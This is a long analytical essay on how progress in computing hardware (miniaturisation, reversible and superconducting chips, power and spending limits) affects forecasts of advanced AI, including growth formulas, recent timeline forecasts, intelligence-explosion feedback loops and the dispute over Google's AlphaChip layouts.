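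The strength of this argument depends on how much computation the brain does with its roughly 20 watts. Moravec's estimate implies that each operation takes 2 × 10⁻¹³ J, about three times what Rubin uses for a 4-bit operation, so chips would already be more efficient than the brain and could still improve. Bostrom's upper estimate implies that moving one bit takes 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ J, half of what Frank considers the practical minimum for a CMOS signal, so conventional chips could hardly be more efficient than the brain.

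Critics reply that reversible circuits and superconducting wires escape these limits. They are right in principle, but this is a weaker argument for a *sudden* jump, because the savings measured or estimated so far are modest and both technologies still need years of development.

Cannell's argument is also limited to energy per operation. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains, so AI can far exceed a single brain's computation without being more energy-efficient. Better algorithms could also suddenly improve AI that runs on existing chips.

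### Where the forecasts went wrong

Forecasters who extrapolated the price or speed of whole computers generally did better than those who calculated when a particular component would reach its limit. Moravec and Bostrom could be wrong about quantum transistors and still get their hardware dates roughly right, because their trends included every way of making computers faster. Frank's power estimate, the energy-winter essay and the GPU model each estimated how far transistors could improve while assuming that the kind of arithmetic would stay the same, but designers changed it. Trends can mislead too, as Kurzweil's annual doubling did, especially when a forecaster picks the fastest recent rate.

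Forecasters made larger errors in going from hardware to AI. Moravec and Bostrom estimated the computation needed to *run* a brain, but training takes far more. A computer with Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 3,000 years to perform the 10²⁵ FLOP used to train GPT-4. Moravec did foresee that manufacturers would train robots on central computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those inside the robots, but even a computer that powerful would need about three years.

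Moravec also underestimated how much people would spend on computing for AI. He thought supercomputers costing tens of millions of dollars were too valuable to use for AI research, so the research would have to wait until the same computing power became cheap. In 2025 buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips.

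## What each hardware path implies for AI timelines

Moravec and Bostrom got their hardware dates roughly right but misjudged how hardware would lead to AI. Forecasters now have data on growth in spending and on progress in chips and algorithms, so they can roughly estimate how much a predicted date for AI depends on chips.

### A formula for the wait

Effective compute grows when developers spend more, when a dollar buys more computation, and when better algorithms need less of it. If each of these improves by a steady factor every year,

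> years to a capability = orders of magnitude still needed ÷ (s + h + a)

where s, h and a are the yearly growth of spending, price-performance and algorithmic efficiency, all in orders of magnitude. Tripling every year, for example, is log₁₀ 3, or 0.48 orders of magnitude a year.

The figures for spending and price-performance below come from Epoch AI's trends of November 2026.

| Source of growth | Factor per year | Orders of magnitude per year |
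|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training runs | 3.5 | 0.54 |
| Price-performance of AI chips | 1.49 | 0.17 |
| Algorithms | 3 | 0.48 |
| Total | about 16 | 1.19 |

Epoch AI also reports that training computation grows fivefold a year. That is roughly the product of the first two rows (3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2), so a forecast that included all three figures would count the same growth twice. Better chips account for only about 15% of the total growth.

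The formula assumes steady growth, although price-performance improves in jumps and spending can't rise forever. It treats the three sources as independent, although researchers need chips to find better algorithms. It leaves out electricity, training data and construction times. It can give a date only if we know how much effective compute the capability needs.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

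The figure for algorithms is the least certain of the three. Gundlach and colleagues estimated it at about 3× a year from the prices of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies compete to host these models, so their prices should stay close to the cost of running them. Dividing the fall in price by the improvement in hardware leaves the contribution of algorithms.

That figure is for running a model. For training, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used a different method in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* and estimated about 3.5× a year.

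The rate at which prices fall varies much more when measured for particular levels of ability. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. These figures include the effects of cheaper hardware and price competition. Earlier work they cite found that prices per token fell 10- to 1,000-fold a year, but the price of an answer falls more slowly because newer models write many more tokens per answer.

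### A capability that needs 1,000 times more

Suppose a capability needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's largest training runs, or three orders of magnitude:

| | Chips keep improving | Chips stop improving |
|---|---|---|
| Spending keeps growing | 2.5 years | 2.9 years |
| Spending stays flat | 4.6 years | 6.3 years |

An end to all chip progress delays the capability by five months if spending keeps growing, but by 20 months if spending stays flat. The hardware path therefore matters most once developers can no longer raise their budgets.

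Uncertainty about chip progress has a modest effect on the wait. Epoch AI's 90% interval for improvement in price-performance is 36–66% a year, which gives a wait of 4.9 to 4.3 years if spending stays flat. The rate of algorithmic progress makes a larger difference. If chips and spending both stand still, the wait falls from 6.3 to 5.5 years if algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, and rises to 13 years if they improve only 1.7-fold a year.

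### How long spending can keep growing

If training costs grew 3.5-fold a year, a run that costs $1 billion now would cost $12 billion in two years and $150 billion in four. By comparison, buyers spent about $196 billion on all AI chips in 2025.

Epoch AI thinks current trends will probably continue through 2030, but its figures imply a limit. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If training computation grows fivefold a year, the largest run's share of that supply doubles every year. Developers can sustain this for a few years if the share is small now.

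Once the share stops rising, training computation can grow only as fast as the supply of chips. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the 1,000-fold case takes 3.4 years. If chips then stopped improving while total spending on them kept growing at the same rate, the same case would take 4.3 years.

Supply can also grow faster than the trend. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped computing power equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second quarter.

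### Power as a limit on growth

Electricity may slow the growth of training before money does. If training computation grows fivefold and chips become 35% more efficient each year, the largest run needs 3.7 times as much power each year. The record capacity of a single data centre doubles every 10 months, or grows 2.3-fold a year. Developers can make up the difference for a while by training for longer or by linking several sites.

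The largest planned site suggests a similar pace of growth, about 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data centre to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, compared with 1.5 million at Colossus 2 now. A gigawatt site takes about 2.1 years to build, so the power available until late 2028 depends mainly on projects already under way.

For a developer with plenty of money but limited power, the growth of the power supply replaces the growth of spending in the formula, and energy efficiency replaces price-performance:

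> years = orders of magnitude still needed ÷ (p + e + a)

Here p is the yearly growth of power and e is the yearly growth of energy efficiency. If power grows 2.3-fold a year and efficiency improves by 35% a year, the 1,000-fold case takes 3.1 years. It takes 3.6 years if efficiency stops improving. Over those 3.1 years, a 1-gigawatt site would have to grow to about 13 gigawatts. If the developer can't get any more power, the 1,000-fold case takes 4.9 years if efficiency keeps improving and 6.3 years if it doesn't.

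### If better algorithms need more chips

Researchers test new algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need chips too. Whitfill and his co-authors modelled the extreme case in which computation for experiments is the only thing that limits algorithmic progress:

> dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the computation spent on experiments. A larger λ means that extra experiments help more, and a larger β means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A eventually settles at λ/β times that of E. Halving the growth rate of computation therefore eventually halves the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency.

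If experiments grow as fast as training, the rates in the first table imply that λ/β is about two-thirds. The 1,000-fold case then changes as follows:

| | Algorithms independent of chips | Algorithms limited by experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All trends continue | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| Chips stop improving, spending grows | 2.9 years | 3.3 years |
| Spending flat, chips improve | 4.6 years | up to 10.4 years |
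| Both stop | 6.3 years | no steady rate |

The 10.4-year figure is an upper estimate, because algorithmic progress wouldn't slow to its new rate immediately. If spending stopped growing and chips stopped improving, developers would keep finding algorithmic improvements, but each would take longer than the last. In this model, chip progress becomes far more important when budgets stop growing, because better chips are then the only way to run more experiments.

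Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to time horizons, the length of tasks, measured by how long a person would need, that an AI system completes with a given reliability. They used OpenAI's spending plans, in which growth in computation slows from about 2028, and assumed that price-performance keeps improving at its 2018 to 2025 rate. Under these assumptions, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them falls in the period of slow growth.

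The experimental evidence covers only part of the model. It comes from comparing language models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. Time horizons rose with training computation at about the same rate in both families, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation after adjusting for differences between families and benchmarks. This supports a stable link between computation and ability when algorithms don't change. It doesn't test whether algorithmic progress depends only on experiments, an assumption that also rules out AI systems speeding up their own development by doing research.

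### Four hardware paths compared

The next table uses the simpler formula with independent algorithms, which improve 3-fold a year. "Money-limited" means the budget stays flat, and "power-limited" means the electricity supply stays flat while money is plentiful. The numbers illustrate how the paths differ and are not forecasts.

| Path | 1,000×, money-limited | 1,000×, power-limited | 1 billion×, money-limited | 1 billion×, power-limited |
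|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miniaturisation continues | 4.6 years | 4.9 years | 13.8 years | 14.8 years |
| Conventional gains without shrinking | 4.9 years | 5.3 years | 14.8 years | 15.9 years |
| Stall | 6.3 years | 6.3 years | 18.9 years | 18.9 years |
| Stall, then an exotic breakthrough in 2038 | 6.3 years | 6.3 years | 18.9 years | 16.8 years |

In the top row, price-performance grows by 49% a year and energy efficiency by 35%. The second row removes the roughly 10% a year that NVIDIA attributes to its manufacturing process, which leaves 35% for price-performance and 23% for energy efficiency. The bottom row assumes no chip progress until 2038 and then a tenfold gain in energy efficiency at the same price per FLOP/s.

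Giving up miniaturisation delays AI timelines by only three to five months in the 1,000-fold case and about a year in the billionfold case. The real delay may be longer, because NVIDIA's breakdown probably understates what smaller transistors contribute. Even so, the timeline stays mostly the same as long as design improvements continue.

The exotic breakthrough comes too late to help in the 1,000-fold case. In the billionfold case, it saves a power-limited developer two years but saves a money-limited one almost no time, because electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI chip. A new technology that also cut the price per FLOP/s tenfold would save both developers two years.

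The billionfold columns depend on a bold assumption about algorithms. In the stall row, algorithms alone have to become a billion times as efficient. If they stopped after a factor of 1,000, a money-limited developer would need about 35 years to get the remaining factor of a million from chips that improve by 49% a year, and electricity costs would end the gains from conventional chips long before that. Exotic hardware would then matter much more.

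### Present forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, publishes detailed AI timelines. One of its milestones is the automated coder, an AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

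The group's newest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, is earlier still. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers or governments deliberately slow down. A company using only such AI researchers would do better than one with the best human researchers and no AI. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

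Their main reason is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, spent 11 weeks investigating how much the AI company Anthropic uses AI to speed up its research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes the central result that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause this and attributes most of the present acceleration to AI.

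This is evidence against a model in which computation alone drives algorithmic progress, unless Anthropic also greatly increased its experiments. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR separated AI's contribution from other causes. The result also covers only one company.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if only algorithmic progress speeds up, its rate has to rise about 2.5- to 3-fold for the growth rate of effective compute to double. Because experiments also limit progress, AI would have to speed up researchers' own work by even more, perhaps tenfold by now. Anthropic employees reported an average speedup of about twelvefold in informal polls, though people often overestimate such gains.

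In the formula, doubling the pace raises the total from 1.19 to 2.39 orders of magnitude a year. A 1,000-fold gain then takes 15 months, and stopping all chip progress would delay it by only five weeks.

Other writers doubt that AI will advance so quickly. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends imply. In OpenAI's data, the length of tasks that AI completes with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the fast forecasts predict. Naam used little data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable figures, so these results don't directly contradict METR's. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives a somewhat less than 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the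 end of 2028.

Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026 gave much later dates. Their median year for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. To count as AGI, AI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts answered before METR published its report.

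### Why exotic hardware matters only to the later dates

A system that arrives in 2027 or 2028 will be trained on conventional chips that factories already make or are about to make. TSMC's next full node enters volume production only in 2028, too late for most of these forecasts. Reversible logic might reach volume production in 2038 if it develops as quickly as FinFETs did. Exotic hardware would then arrive eight to ten years after an automated coder forecast for 2028 or 2030. Even if the coder came five years later than forecast, it would still come before the hardware.

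A date of 2050 leaves 12 years for a technology that arrives in 2038. How much it helps depends on what else is still improving:

> years saved = log₁₀(gain from the new hardware) ÷ yearly growth from everything else

A tenfold gain from new hardware saves ten months if spending, chips and algorithms all keep their present pace, and two years if only algorithms do. If algorithms stop improving, spending stops growing and conventional chips improve by 6% a year, the same gain equals 40 years of progress.

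The effect of better hardware on an expert's forecast depends on the reasons for that forecast. At present rates, effective compute would grow by about 28 orders of magnitude by 2050, which is physically impossible. An expert who expects AGI in 2050 may think growth will slow long before then, in which case better hardware in the 2030s could bring the date forward. Or they may think AGI needs ideas nobody has yet, and that cheaper chips would help only by making experiments cheaper.

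### Whether computation is the obstacle

More computation doesn't automatically produce every capability. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three of four measures show that progress sped up, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The frontier of Epoch's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since these models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Yet training computation has grown at the same rate, fivefold a year, since 2020.

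A new method can therefore shift a forecast date more than several years of better chips would, and its timing is hard to predict. Reasoning could in principle enter the formula as a jump in algorithmic efficiency, but part of the gain comes from using more computation when the model runs, because reasoning models write far more text for each answer.

More computing power might not remove some obstacles to AI progress. Lifland thinks a shortage of suitable training data would probably lengthen timelines somewhat, because the group's model assumes that data improve in step with algorithms. If data or long real-world experiments are the main limit on progress, all four hardware paths imply nearly the same timeline.

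### An unknown requirement

Nobody knows how much more compute an automated coder or AGI will require. If the true requirement is 1,000 times larger than a forecaster assumes, the date is 2.5 years later if all current trends continue, or 4.6 years later if spending stays flat. The 2.5-year delay is about six times the delay that an end to chip progress would cause.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated the requirement in three ways. It extrapolated the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, the revenue of the leading AI company, and coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. The uplift method doesn't even need a figure for computation in its simplest form. Kokotajlo assumed an uplift of 2 at the time, with the excess over 1 doubling every five months, and an automated coder at an uplift of 20:

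> months = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21

That gives a date around May 2028. All three methods produced similar dates, which the forecasters found encouraging. The agreement is limited evidence, since the same people chose the inputs for all three and acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. The calculation also depends implicitly on hardware, because uplift would probably stop doubling every five months if computation stopped growing.

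### Running many copies

A trained model's effect on the world depends on how many copies of it can work at once. Suppose an AI worker uses a trillion weights for each token and writes 50 tokens per second, which takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. A million such workers would perform 10²⁷ FLOP in four months, about 50 times the estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train GPT-4.

Replacing a large workforce would take much more hardware. If chips run at 10% of their peak speed, 100 million of these workers would need 100 million H100s, which would draw about 70 gigawatts at full power. Running the same workforce on NVIDIA's Rubin chips, using 4-bit numbers, would take under 7 gigawatts. Energy efficiency therefore affects how quickly AI spreads, even if it hardly affects when the first system arrives. The real number of copies would also depend on memory.

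If capacity for running agents keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, operators could run 100 times as many copies after three years without making the model any cheaper to run. Demand can grow faster, though. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently doubled about every month, while capacity doubles every five and a half months.

If the price of running a model of fixed ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, it drops 100-fold in two to three years. If chips stopped improving and only algorithms got better, at 3-fold a year, the same reduction would take a little over four years. Users don't always save money, because they tend to move to more capable models that use more computation. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a whole benchmark stayed level or rose even as the price of reaching any given score fell.

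## AI systems that improve chips

Better chips help developers build better AI, and AI systems can in turn do some chip research and engineering. If they do enough of it, reversible or superconducting hardware could arrive much sooner than earlier changes in chip technology suggest.

### Three feedback loops

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design even better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, divide this process into three loops:

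- **Software.** AI finds better algorithms and training data, which produce better AI.
- **Chip technology.** AI takes over the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML.
- **Chip production.** AI and robots build and run chip factories.

The loops have very different delays. Training a leading model takes about three months, and developers can test some improvements to a finished model within a day. A factory can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but printing as many chips as already exist takes about a year. New manufacturing machines take longer, because ASML must build them and chipmakers must install them, and a new factory takes years.

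Davidson and his co-authors expect AI to automate the loops in the same order. AI companies have direct access to data on their own software work. Chip research is more varied, depends on knowledge that specialists pass on to apprentices, and needs physical experiments. Chip production also needs capable robots.

A loop speeds up only if doubling the research effort more than doubles the result. For software, Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* starts with a measurement from computer vision, where efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of research. Five adjustments raise this figure to 4 and then lower it to a final estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. In Forethought's model, 1.2 means that each doubling of software initially takes about 3% less time than the one before, while 0.4 means that each takes about 37% longer. The software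 loop could therefore speed up or slow down.

Doubling all the inputs to chip research has historically led to about five doublings of chip performance per dollar. But those inputs included laboratories and equipment as well as researchers, so more thinking alone would achieve less.

### How much room each loop has

In March 2025, Forethought estimated how far each loop could go before physics stops it, leaving aside regulation and other human constraints:

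| Loop | Main delay | Room, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Software | weeks to months | about 12 |
| Chip technology | months to years | about 2 within CMOS, about 6 near the Landauer limit |
| Chip production | years | about 5 with energy captured on Earth |

The figures for chip technology are the 200-fold and 3-million-fold gains in energy efficiency discussed earlier. To reach the 3-million-fold gain, about four of the six orders of magnitude would have to come from exotic hardware.

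The production figure is the product of two factors. Forethought put AI's share of the world's electricity at 0.1–0.3% and assumed it could grow 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could raise the world's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Multiplying the two gives a 300,000-fold increase, or a little over five orders of magnitude. Capturing all of the sun's energy in space would add about nine more.

The software figure compares AI training with human learning:

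1. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 years of learning.
2. Forethought assumed that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP. If each FLOP were as useful as one in the brain, people would learn with 100,000 times less computation, which leaves at least five orders of magnitude of room.
3. Learning could become more efficient than it is in people. Forethought allowed four to ten orders of magnitude for this, so the total is 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

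The last step combines seven guesses, which the later Forethought study lists:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Factor |
|---|---|
| More data | 10 to 100,000 |
| Only relevant data | 3 to 10 |
| Better data | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| The best of human variation combined | 3 to 10 |
| Better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 |

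Multiplying the low ends of the ranges gives about 7,000, and multiplying the high ends gives about 10¹⁴. Forethought considered the upper figure extremely high, suspected some double counting, and reduced it to 10¹⁰.

The factor for more data is the largest. It comes from a rule that language models should be trained on 20 pieces of data per adjustable number. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses but receives only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years, if one arrives per second. If each synapse counts as one adjustable number, the brain should get two million times as much data under this rule. Nobody knows whether the rule applies to brains.

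The second step is also uncertain. Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed would leave six orders of magnitude of room in that step, and Bostrom's upper estimate would leave three. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, its author said he had interviewed people about possible gains beyond the brain and asked others to review the results. He called the estimates "especially speculative". For comparison, the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2 rose by two orders of magnitude in three years, and Forethought did not know of a much larger gain over any period.

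The later study gives a total of 6 to 16, counted from the first AI that can fully automate AI research. Even the low end is three times the room for improvement Forethought sees in conventional chips. If that is roughly right, developers could gain a great deal from software before they needed exotic hardware.

### What AI has done in chip design

The best-documented case is AlphaChip, a Google system that places the large blocks of a chip, such as memories. Their positions determine how long the wires are and how quickly signals arrive. AlphaChip puts the blocks on a grid one at a time. It then receives a score based on wire length, component density and wiring congestion, and learns from many attempts which placements score well. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, reported that AlphaChip produced layouts as good as or better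 than those of human engineers in under six hours.

Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in its products. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, count 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in the next generation, Trillium, and 7 in Google's Axion server processor. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*, these layouts had 3.2% less wire than human experts' layouts in the v5e and 6.2% less in Trillium. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* also credits AlphaChip with shorter design cycles and faster chips.

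A newer system, AlphaEvolve, uses language models to propose and improve programs and designs. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve is now a regular tool for designing TPUs. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, says that Google has built a circuit designed by AlphaEvolve into the next generation of TPUs. He describes the circuit as counterintuitive and efficient but gives no figure for its efficiency. AlphaEvolve also found better rules for which data to keep in fast memory in two days, work that had taken people months.

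AI could also write the code that describes a chip and verify that the design works as intended. Chen and colleagues list both in their ten-year roadmap as tasks that language models should automate.

### The dispute over Google's layouts

*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) tested AlphaChip independently and found that older methods often did better. Igor Markov, author of the 2014 paper on the limits of computation, also questioned the original claims about AlphaChip, drawing on an early version of that study and an unpublished one he had co-written at Google.

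Goldie and her co-authors replied that the test had severely weakened their method. They said the critics had skipped training AlphaChip on other chips first, a step that cuts the time needed to reach the same result from about 48 hours to 6. The critics had also used 26 processes instead of 512 to collect experience, stopped training early, and chosen old 45 nm and 12 nm designs. *Nature*, which had published the original paper, investigated and upheld it in September 2024.

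Both sides have a stake in the outcome. Goldie and her co-authors helped create AlphaChip. Markov works for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and Kahng helped develop a rival method.

A revised version of the critics' study, from November 2025 or later, addresses most of these objections. Cheng and his co-authors started from the trained model that Google released, doubled the recommended training, used 256 processes to collect training data and added 7 nm designs. They compared AlphaChip with simulated annealing, an old method that makes random changes to a layout and mostly keeps the ones that improve it. Simulated annealing produced layouts with less wire in seven of nine test cases, while AlphaChip's layouts had better timing in six. Human experts generally beat AlphaChip on the larger designs. For one processor, AlphaChip used about 21,500 CPU-hours, simulated annealing about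 900 and a commercial program fewer than three.

These tests show that good conventional software can compete with AlphaChip on public designs with far less computation. They can't show how well AlphaChip works on Google's own chips, because Google has not released all of its data and code. Goldie and her co-authors argue that the TPU project is too valuable for Google to use inferior layouts just to support a research paper. That is a sound reason to think the layouts are good, but other software might have done as well.

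In either case, the energy saving is probably small. In one of the critics' 12 nm tests, the commercial program's layout had 34% less wire than AlphaChip's but used only 5% less power. At that ratio, Trillium's 6.2% reduction in wire length would cut power by about 1%, and only in the blocks that AlphaChip placed. By comparison, a single new process node is expected to cut power by 25–30%.

### Which stages AI could shorten

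AI could speed up the development of exotic hardware most where a computer can check the result:

| Stage | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Device | simulating materials and switches | making and measuring samples |
| Circuit and design tools | searching for designs, writing and checking software | testing real chips |
| Compiler | translating programs, adapting AI models | final tests on the hardware |
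| Factory process | choosing experiments, tracing defects | fabrication runs and reliability tests |
| Volume production | planning | building factories and machines |

In his *Scaling Path* talk, Frank estimated that conventional development of reversible computing would cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars over decades. He thought that with enough help from AI it might cost tens of millions and take about a decade, though he added that this "may just be wishful thinking". He hoped AI would optimise circuits, discover new ones, automate design and train engineers.

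Faster design alone has a limited effect. If each test chip takes four months to design, three to manufacture and two to test, a project that needs six in succession takes 54 months. If AI reduced the design time to zero, the project would still take 30 months. If better simulations also halved the number of test chips, it would take 15 months. AI could therefore save as much time by avoiding failed experiments as by designing faster.

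AI systems could help reversible CMOS the most, because its remaining problems are mostly in design. An AI system could try many circuits using automatic checks like those in Thornton's RENESIS program. But Frank also wants transistors that leak less and cheaper ways to stack active layers, and developing these would require work in factories.

Superconducting computers need dense cold memory and new manufacturing processes, so their developers depend more on physical experiments. AI could help adapt models to the imperfect memory cells in analogue arrays, but engineers would still have to wait months to see how the cells drift.

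### Whether exotic hardware would soon follow advanced AI

In the fastest scenario that Davidson and colleagues find plausible, software improves by at least six orders of magnitude within months. The resulting AI greatly shortens the delays in developing and producing chips. A data centre performing 10²¹ FLOP/s could run a million AI researchers if each needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. These researchers could study many designs at once and invent faster ways to build factories.

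The paper cites fruit flies as evidence that production could eventually be very fast, since a fly population, brains included, can double in about a day under good conditions. This is a weak guide to chip factories because, as the paper acknowledges, a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs.

The opposing view is that experiments and factories would limit the pace. Chen and colleagues note that AI changes over months, while hardware changes over years. For example, most of EUV lithography's long development went into making it work in a factory. More researchers would have helped, but they would still have needed light sources, masks and machines to test.

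Extra researchers also get in each other's way. In Forethought's software model, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about four times as fast if computing power for experiments stays fixed. Hardware researchers sharing a fixed number of laboratories could face a similar limit. Davidson and his co-authors also consider slower scenarios plausible, including one in which software progress slows after about three orders of magnitude and the chip loops start slowly.

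The disagreement is mostly about how far simulation can replace experiments. The case for fast progress is more convincing for designing reversible circuits than for developing new materials or building factories, although very capable AI might also find quicker ways to do physical work.

Suppose that a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2028 and that exotic hardware would otherwise reach volume production in 2038. If AI made all the remaining work five times as fast, the hardware would arrive in 2030. If half of the work could not go faster, it would arrive in 2034. In both cases the hardware arrives after advanced AI, so it can't have caused it. The hardware would affect how far AI improves afterwards and how many copies can run.

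Weaker AI could speed up hardware development before then. If today's systems cut a third off the 12 years from 2026 to 2038, exotic hardware would arrive in 2034, still years after the earliest forecasts for advanced AI. Such hardware could help bring about advanced AI only if advanced AI arrives in the mid-2030s or later.
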